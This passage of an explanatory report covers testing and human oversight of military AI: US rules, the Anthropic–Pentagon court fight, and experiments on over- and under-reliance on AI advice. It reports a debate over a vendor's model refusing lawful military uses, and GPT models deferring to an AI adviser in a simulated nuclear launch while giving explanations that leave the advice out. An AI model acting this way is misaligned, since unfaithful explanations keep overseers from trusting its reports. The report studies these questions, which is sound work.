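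People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed serious dangers, partly because its writers already assumed the Nimrod was safe. The third column of the table helps counter this bias, especially if someone outside the project fills it in.

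### American and allied testing rules

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in 2023. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says this phrase is not clearly defined. The 2023 version was still current in June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update to account for AI's changing capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

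The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law. The bill would set testing criteria and create a database of failures and near misses. It would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent test office, responsible for ensuring these systems work against adaptive enemies. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

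Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the office's staff roughly in half in May 2025, allowing seven days for the change. According to the War on the Rocks article, the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of release. It also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Running 3,000 independent trials for each use in 30 days would mean 100 a day, with no time left to fix faults. The War on the Rocks article argues that the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks and doesn't have enough staff or computing power to test models that change every few months.

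The strategy also requires every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with NATO's 2021 principles for AI, which call for testing within explicit, well-defined use cases throughout a system's life. An assurance case has to cover specific uses, so when a contract leaves them open, someone in the Pentagon has to define and test each one. Britain already requires safety cases for military equipment. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds rules for AI and makes named senior officers responsible for following them.

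Testing will matter more if people check AI systems' actions less, because they will have fewer chances to catch errors before the errors take effect. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

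### Fielding sooner or testing longer

While testers evaluate a system, soldiers go without the protection it might give them. Suppose ten drones attack a base each month and four get through. If a new jammer would halve the number that get through, each extra month of testing means two more hits.

In September 2026 Hegseth told officials who approve counter-drone systems to treat delay as a risk. In a memo described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he tells them to reuse other services' test results and to grant interim approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk. They may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Old trials are still good evidence about an unchanged system doing the same job, so this rule is sensible as long as officials interpret "material change" strictly.

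Armed forces also learn about a system by using it. A thousand crews will meet more kinds of weather and enemy tricks in a month than a test range can stage in a year. But the forces learn only from the errors that crews notice and report, and the enemy learns too. The War on the Rocks article predicts that operators will distrust and bypass a model whose failures nobody has documented. They could just as easily trust it too much, as the Patriot crews did.

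A unit can increase its use of an AI system gradually as evidence builds up. After n uses without a failure, it can expect at most about 3m/n failures in the next m uses, if conditions stay the same. After 300 such uses, for example, it should expect no more than about one failure in the next 100. That may be acceptable if a failure means a late delivery, but not if it means a strike on a bus. The case for speed is strongest for narrow defensive systems such as the jammer, where delay can get people killed and success can be clearly measured. It is much weaker for putting a new general-purpose model into targeting within 30 days.

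### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Trials can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is low enough. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court in a dispute that was partly about who should decide.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the limits came from knowledge of how the models fail, not from second-guessing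 military operations. Anthropic also objected on legal and ethical grounds, saying that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance and that removing the limits would contradict its values.

Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February 2026, but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems and keep a veto over lawful operations. In its view, decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. A commander also needs to know that a tool won't refuse a lawful order halfway through an operation.

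On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that AP says is meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She wrote that Anthropic has no backdoor into deployed versions of Claude, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

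The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block functions the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the designation did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's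 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the court overturns the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

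Anthropic and the Pentagon both argued that Claude might be unreliable, Anthropic because it feared Claude would attempt a task and fail, and the Pentagon because it feared Claude would refuse. Tests could measure how often a given version fails or refuses, but not whether Anthropic would change a later version. Neither court decided whether Claude is accurate enough to control a weapon.

Accountable officials seem to be the right people to decide how much risk to accept in war, but they need good evidence about how large the risk is. Razin and Alexander warn that vendors usually gain from maximising trust. But Anthropic was arguing against wider use of its own product, which gives its warning some weight but doesn't prove it right. Officials who overrule such a warning should be able to point to independent trials with their own weapons and operators, though the cuts to the Pentagon's test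 office make those trials harder to run.

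## Over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments

Independent trials need real operators because people can get poor results from a good system. Testers may know that a detector misses 5 percent of launchers without knowing how often its crew will act on a false alarm or dismiss a correct one. Researchers call these tendencies automation bias and algorithm aversion, respectively. A few recent experiments have measured them in military tasks, some with cadets or military personnel.

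### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on wrong output, such as reporting a fuel tanker as a launcher because the detector flagged it. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert, such as passing over a launcher that the detector didn't flag. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes cases in which people side with the system even though other information contradicts it. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a version of this among commanders, "accept-and-forget thinking", in which information arrives so fast that they assume the machine has already vetted it.

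Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's output when the evidence favours relying on it. A person can both over-rely and under-rely on the same tool. For example, an operator might accept too many of the launcher detector's flags in fog and too few in daylight. If a commander told this operator to "trust the system more", that would fix the daylight errors but add to the ones in fog.

### Why people follow or reject advice

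Following a system saves effort, which is often why an armed force bought it. It saves the most effort where errors are hardest to find. Suppose an analyst needs ten seconds to look at each vehicle on the highway from the earlier example. Checking all 590 flagged vehicles takes about an hour and 40 minutes and removes 495 false alarms. Checking the 9,410 unflagged vehicles takes 26 hours and finds five launchers. Most analysts would stop looking at unflagged vehicles. Whether that counts as bias depends on how much damage a missed launcher can do.

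A system's past accuracy also increases over-reliance, since people who keep checking and find nothing tend to check less. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of automation bias research found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a tool more accurate can therefore reduce the team's errors by a smaller percentage than the tool's. Suppose a tool makes five errors in 100 cases and its operators catch three, leaving two. If an update cuts the tool's errors to one and the operators no longer catch any, one remains. The update has cut the tool's errors by 80 percent but the team's by only 50 percent.

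Workload and time pressure leave people less attention for checking AI advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research by Chong and colleagues in which people who doubted their own ability accepted AI advice more readily. Some of them blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes and kept relying on a poor system. Very confident people can instead reject good advice. People also tend to be more averse to using AI after they have seen a system fail, and when more depends on the decision.

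Experience has no consistent effect on over-reliance. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* mentions a study of mammogram reading in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation. But in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. This may be because experienced pilots had spent years with automation that rarely failed, while the radiologists' experience was mostly in reading images.

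### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested how adults use advice on a military task. The roughly 9,000 participants lived in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples were nationally representative, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five images with feedback and no time limit. Then they judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features partly or completely hidden. After each answer, except in about one round in nine, a supposed team member offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the team member as either an AI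 algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After advice from the algorithm, they switched 3.5 percentage points more often on the harder images, and 1.7 points more often when the instructions called the algorithm extensively tested. Skill had a larger effect. Participants who got every practice image wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after the algorithm's advice, while those who got every one right switched 18 percent of the time. Participants preferred a well-tested human to a well-tested algorithm, but preferred an algorithm still in testing to a human still in training.

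The best-known result relates people's reliance on AI to their background in it, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. They had predicted that people with the least background would shun AI, people with a little would trust it too much, and people with the most would rely on it about the right amount. This prediction borrows from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice did follow a curve: it was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

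It is less clear that the curve runs from aversion through over-reliance to calibration. Switching was not always an error, because the advice was wrong only about half the time. The people with the most background also switched less (16 percent) than those with the least (20 percent). If the 20 percent rate is a sign of aversion, the 16 percent rate can't be a sign of calibration unless the people with the most background were also better at choosing when to switch.

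Some evidence suggests that they were. Horowitz and Kahn looked separately at people who had done badly in practice and measured what share of their switches corrected a mistake instead of creating one. The share rose from about 50 percent among those with little AI background to nearly 70 percent among those with a lot. This supports the theory better than the curve does, though the effect was clearest among people who had done badly in practice.

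The upper end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with more background in it may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they take surveys.

The task was harder than it sounds. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice images right, or 53 percent, when guessing would average 50 percent. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The experiment therefore shows more about people who can't do the task and want help than about trained analysts who have their own views.

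### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. They focused on the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide.

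Kahn and colleagues' main finding is that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Both figures understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it, because the totals appear to include every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the advice was right. Each person had five easy rounds, and about four in nine should have included AI advice. That gives roughly 1,560 rounds for the civilians and 524 for the cadets, close to the reported 1,592 and 516. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to only the rounds with wrong advice, and its estimates are about twice as high.

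| Easy rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of wrong-advice rounds (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of right-advice rounds (if half the advice was right) | about 90% | about 89% |

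The cadets did better by either measure. The model's 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets' rate and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the civilians'. But the relevant figures for how often people accept wrong advice are one time in 12 for cadets and nearly one in five for civilians.

Even these figures include people who could not have switched to the wrong answer because they had already given it, whereas the reliance ratios described earlier leave them out. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for civilians), about 11 percent of the cadets who started with the right answer gave it up, compared with 35 percent of the civilians. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that the real gap may be wider than the published one.

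The evidence for algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in about 45 percent of trials among both cadets and civilians, and conclude that people were far more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. But if the advice was right in about half the trials, they counted aversion in about 90 percent of those trials. For all of these to be real rejections, people's first answers would have to be wrong about 90 percent of the time, on a question where random guesses would be wrong only half the time. The counts almost certainly include people who were right at first, saw the system agree and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may fail to switch because they are confident in their first answer, not because they distrust the system. The 45 percent figure therefore can't show how common aversion was, or that cadets and civilians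 were equally prone to it.

The adviser's description in the instructions also affected the cadets. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians' rates were nearly equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Overall switching is about twice as high in the paper's summary tables, so the direction of this result is more certain than its size. Paying attention to reports of testing is a good habit, but it didn't help here because the "well tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one.

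### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and military decisions probably helped, but they write that the cause is beyond the scope of their paper. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further and presents their study as proof that training works.

The biggest obstacle is that every civilian took the test in 2022 and every cadet in 2025, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of being a cadet from that of three more years of public experience with chatbots. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft images had not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair, but people's attitudes to advice may still have changed. The second fits badly with Horowitz and Kahn's curve, because the civilians' average score on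 the AI index was 0.25, close to the peak, where a little more background should lead to less switching. Kahn and colleagues also accept that some of the cadets' higher scores reflect their greater exposure to AI tools since 2022.

The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one academy, which selects its students. Among the cadets, 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians, and 59 percent were studying science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the civilians. The cadets were also much better at the practice task, perhaps because they tried harder. Their course director had invited them by email and offered a little course credit, and 45 percent of those invited finished the survey.

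The statistical model controlled for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. The difference between cadets and civilians remained, and none of these factors predicted who would follow wrong advice. That makes it harder to attribute the difference to what cadets had learned about AI, at least as the index measured it. Their habits of checking, general military training or interest in the task could also explain the result.

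A better test would give the exercise to cadets before and after the relevant course, and compare them with a group that takes the course later. Testing civilian students in the same year would also help. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so even a proven effect at West Point might not apply to a sergeant with minimal training.

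### Israeli military personnel and targeting advice

Research with Israeli military personnel points towards under-reliance. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, used a replica of the interface and functions of a real AI system for military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 people. It reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, contrary to the common fear of automation bias. The aversion appeared especially in scenarios where a strike would do a lot of harm to civilians, and explanations of the system's output reduced the aversion.

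A replica of a working system is much closer to the job than a quiz about wing shapes, and the sample is more than eight times the size of West Point's. Still, officers who reject more strikes when more civilians are at risk are not always misjudging the system. In the earlier example, a wrongful strike was nine times as bad as a miss, so a recommendation with a 95 percent chance of being right clears the 90 percent threshold. If more civilians are nearby and a wrongful strike is 50 times as bad, the threshold rises to 98 percent and the officer should refuse the same recommendation. The officer can have the same calibrated trust in the system in both cases.

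To distinguish aversion to AI from caution about a strike, researchers can compare how often officers refuse a strike recommendation from an AI system and an identical one from a human analyst with the same record. If officers refuse both equally often, their doubts are about the strike, but if they refuse only the AI's, their doubts are about the AI.

Fear of blame could lead to either over-reliance or under-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful action more harshly than equally harmful inaction. An officer who expects to be judged this way may find it safer to reject a recommendation to strike and to accept one to hold fire, even if the same software produced both.

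### A false warning of nuclear attack

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao describes an experiment about a more extreme decision. The experiment comes from an undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarised on the online Effective Altruism Forum, mentioning that they might seek publication. The set-up resembles the situation of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false.

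The 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to view 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the assessment gave a 67 percent chance of attack and recommended a strike.

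Of the people whose AI adviser had been reliable until then, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an adviser. Among those whose AI adviser had made one glaring error in an earlier crisis, 9.1 percent launched.

Participants tended to strike once they put the chance of an enemy launch above about 61 percent. The AI's estimate was 67 percent, so the advice may have worked by bringing anyone who adopted that figure just past the point at which people usually fired. Deferring to a machine is often reasonable because it may have information the operator lacks, but this AI's assessment used only the 25 indicators that participants could see for themselves.

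The groups were small. The percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, three among 34 and four among 44, so the main result depends on about eight extra launches. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. Tao also notes that no group received advice from a human. A confident human expert might have persuaded as many people, in which case the experiment would show deference to advisers in general.

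The third group's result is encouraging, but the experiment tested people only with a false alarm. Someone who now ignores the AI entirely would pass that test as easily as someone who has learned to check it. To tell the two apart, the experiment would need a sixth crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were hard to read.

Tao also put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the survey, ten times in each condition. Without advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. With a previously reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. GPT-3.5's explanations for five of its nine launches did not mention the advice and described the indicators as dangerous. Both models are old and the samples are tiny, but a headquarters that uses one model to check another should at least hide the first model's answer from the second.

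### What officers say they trust

Surveys of serving officers have mostly asked about attitudes. In October 2023 Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services draw their future generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition includes both trust and reliance, but the survey measured only what officers said.

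Nearly 100 officers each read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI-enhanced military technology in a possible war with a major power. The survey varied nine attributes at random, including whether the technology was lethal, how precise it was, who supervised it and how many civilians it might kill. Officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. Because the attributes varied independently, Lushenko could compare average ratings with and without each one. This method, called a conjoint experiment, can reveal preferences that people would find hard to explain if asked directly.

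Officers gave higher ratings to technologies that were precise, non-lethal and under human supervision. Trust also rose when a technology protected civilians and friendly forces and contributed to the mission, and when international bodies oversaw its use. Trust fell sharply for autonomous systems that would carry out strikes. In Lushenko's account for the Modern War Institute, one officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems with no accountable human. That standard is ambiguous, because the launcher detector labelled 95 percent of vehicles correctly on the highway even though 84 percent of its flags were false.

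In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and Sparrow, notes that researchers often assume junior personnel will trust AI. These cadets trusted it more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept systems that misidentified targets, especially if the systems contributed a lot to the mission.

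This is consistent with the West Point results, since Lushenko compared what cadets and senior officers said, and Kahn and colleagues compared how cadets and civilians acted. It also suggests a danger that the aircraft test can't detect, which is that a lieutenant may know a system is often wrong and use it anyway because the mission seems worth the errors. More accurate trust wouldn't change that decision, but a clear rule about acceptable error rates might.

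Lushenko's officers were volunteers from two colleges and don't represent the US forces as a whole. He also warns that the trust they reported may partly reflect norms set by their leaders rather than their own views. An officer whose superiors regularly praise AI may rate it four for trust while privately thinking it deserves a two.

### From surveys to combat

Stated trust seems to be a poor guide to how people use a system. On a trust index from 0 to 1, the West Point cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, yet the civilians accepted wrong advice more than twice as often. The two groups differed more clearly on whether AI is on balance more accurate than people. Among cadets, disagreement exceeded agreement by 7 percentage points, while among civilians agreement led by 27 points. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies...* (2023), Lushenko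 makes the related point that officers may sign off on systems they distrust. A commander's signature on a request for a new system is therefore weak evidence of confidence in it.

Preferences may also change with danger. Macdonald and Schneider reported in 2017 that troops who coordinate air support trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed this and may have been right about the drones' performance, but a unit that wants a pilot overhead could still refuse or delay drone support.

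Hypothetical tasks are useful because researchers know the right answer and can repeat the same error for hundreds of people. Participants' error rates don't carry over well to real operations, partly because real tools are wrong much less often than the adviser in the aircraft test. Suppose an operator accepts 18 percent of wrong advice and rejects 10 percent of right advice. If half the advice is wrong, 100 decisions will include nine mistaken acceptances and five mistaken rejections. If only 5 percent is wrong, there will be about one mistaken acceptance and nine or ten mistaken rejections. The operator's habits are the same, but most of the mistakes now come from under-reliance instead of over-reliance. In practice the habits would probably change too, since operators tend to check a tool less when it is nearly always right.

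None of the aircraft tests measured errors of omission. The adviser either gave an identification or was unreachable, so participants never had to notice something it had missed. Much surveillance consists of watching a screen for hours while the software flags nothing, and the tests did not measure how well cadets or civilians would do this.

Real danger could make people rely on AI either more or less than they do in experiments, as Tao points out. With lives at stake, they may try harder than they would in an online survey, and leaders may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the general public is. But stress and time pressure make it harder to think independently, and a real system might draw on thousands of indicators instead of 25. Its operators might also have seen it work for years, whereas Tao's participants had seen it work four times. The pressures towards over-reliance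 seem stronger in routine surveillance, but the Israeli results suggest that reluctance may outweigh them in a decision to kill, although that experiment also put no lives at risk.

Soldiers also rarely decide alone. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A crew ordered to accept the system's identifications unless it can disprove them can act on a wrong one even if its members aren't biased toward trusting the system. Tests of individuals wouldn't detect this, so the researchers suggest experiments with whole teams. They also want to test mid-career sergeants and officers, who will often use these systems and may respond differently from 22-year-old cadets.

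## Whether human approval catches machine errors

When critics warn that AI makes targeting dangerously fast, defence officials tend to answer that a person still approves every strike. Witnesses before Congress challenged that answer on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their view that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The officials' answer depends on an argument with four premises:

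1. The person has time to check what the machine proposes.
2. The person has information that doesn't come from the machine or its sources.
3. The person is competent to judge that information.
4. The person has the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper.

If all four are true, the person should catch most of the machine's errors. If one is false, approval may be little more than a formality. Some people defend human approval because they think someone should answer for a killing, regardless of how many errors the person catches. But it seems unfair to blame a commander for an error he had no way to detect.

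### Time to check

Suppose 20 reviewers are on duty at every hour of the day. Together they have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes a day. At 1,000 targets a day, each target gets about 29 minutes, and at 5,000 it gets under six. These inputs are illustrative and generous, because keeping 20 people on duty takes about 60 people working eight-hour shifts, and the calculation leaves no time for meals, briefings or discussion of hard cases. If two reviewers have to look at every target, the times halve.

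The lower rate is realistic, since Claude and Maven proposed about that many targets on the first day of the Iran war. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the attackers hit over 3,000 targets in the first days, and that mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions lacked funds. None of this shows how many people reviewed each target or for how long.

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, software that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred cases found the software right about 90 percent of the time, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the data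 behind them. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people did not belong on it. Confirming that a target is male can only catch the mistakes that involve women, and spending ten minutes on that check instead of 20 seconds would not catch more of them.

The Israeli army replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that it was a list of people to attack, and pointed to rules that require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers and the army may both be right about the examinations, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. The denial about prediction is harder to accept,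 because the *Guardian* pointed to a February 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel explained how machine learning had used data on known Hamas members to find others. He also stressed that people made the decisions.

In December 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, again largely from unnamed sources, that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one when the war began. Some soldiers reportedly attacked without any. This supports the claim that the army relaxed its checks, but it is much less certain that 20-second reviews were typical.

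Plenty of time doesn't guarantee a good check either. On 29 August 2021 US forces followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, decided that its driver, who worked for an aid group, was preparing a bomb attack, and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The analysts kept collecting observations during the eight hours, but they misread those too.

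### Information from another source

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person who caught a machine's error. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet command centre when the computer, using data from early-warning satellites, reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. It assigned the warning its highest level of reliability. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

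Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He knew the system was new and still had faults. Operators watching for missiles by other means told him they saw none. Neither the operators' reports nor his beliefs about American strategy came from the computer, so its fault could not affect them.

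The other premises were also more or less true. Petrov had minutes to think, and no rule limited how long he could take. He was an engineer who understood the system, and he told the BBC in 2013 that colleagues with purely military training would have raised the alarm. He could choose what to report, although he recalled that the protocol was to go by the computer's readings. Still, he put his chance of being right at only about 50 percent.

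Petrov's case is weak evidence of how often people catch errors, since it is a single case, remembered because he succeeded. He also couldn't launch anything himself. His superiors could also have noticed the mistake, and some historians of the Soviet nuclear forces doubt that his superiors would have retaliated on this warning alone.

### A correct display and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, displays them to the crew and controls the ship's missiles. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain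 that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

Fogarty traced the confusion to a stray identification code. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used, and an operator had probably left a code reader pointed there. The reader picked up a military code, which the operator attached to the airliner. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and Fogarty thought that the crew, under stress, then unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit the attack they expected. He called this "scenario fulfillment".

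The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and an operator could tell whether an aircraft was climbing only by comparing successive numbers on a small screen. Aegis had correct data on the airliner, but it displayed the decisive fact in a form that a frightened person could easily misread.

The captain had full authority to hold fire, and a console in the same room showed the aircraft's correct altitude. But he had under four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft as a threat and deciding to shoot, and he relied on what his crew told him. Someone suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and he raised a hand to acknowledge it. Commanders often learn what a machine has found through other people, so they can approve a mistaken attack even when the machine is right.

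### Army and Navy habits

In the two Patriot shootings of 2003, by contrast, the machine was wrong and the crews went along with it. On 23 March the software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Their battery lacked its normal communications with other units, so they had little information except the system's own. The inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

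Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how a different safeguard failed ten days later. Patriot units had begun to keep their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire without a person's decision. On 2 April, a battalion's officers saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but was probably a false track caused by interference between Patriot radars. They ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, killing the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The officers had the authority to refuse to fire, but they didn't realise that they had to decide before ordering the launchers to "ready".

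Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. Patriot crews deferred to the system by default. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, criticised their training as largely rote drills. Navy crews expected to direct Aegis. They set rules in advance for what it could do by itself and against which kinds of target, and a switch kept it from firing until someone turned a key.

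The comparison that makes the Navy's habits look better isn't quite fair, because Patriot crews have to stop ballistic missiles that arrive within minutes, which gave the Army a good reason to automate. The Navy's preference for human judgment can also fail, as it did when the *Vincennes* crew believed themselves over a correct display. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's approach works only if the crew can tell when they know better than the machine.

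### The Minab school strike

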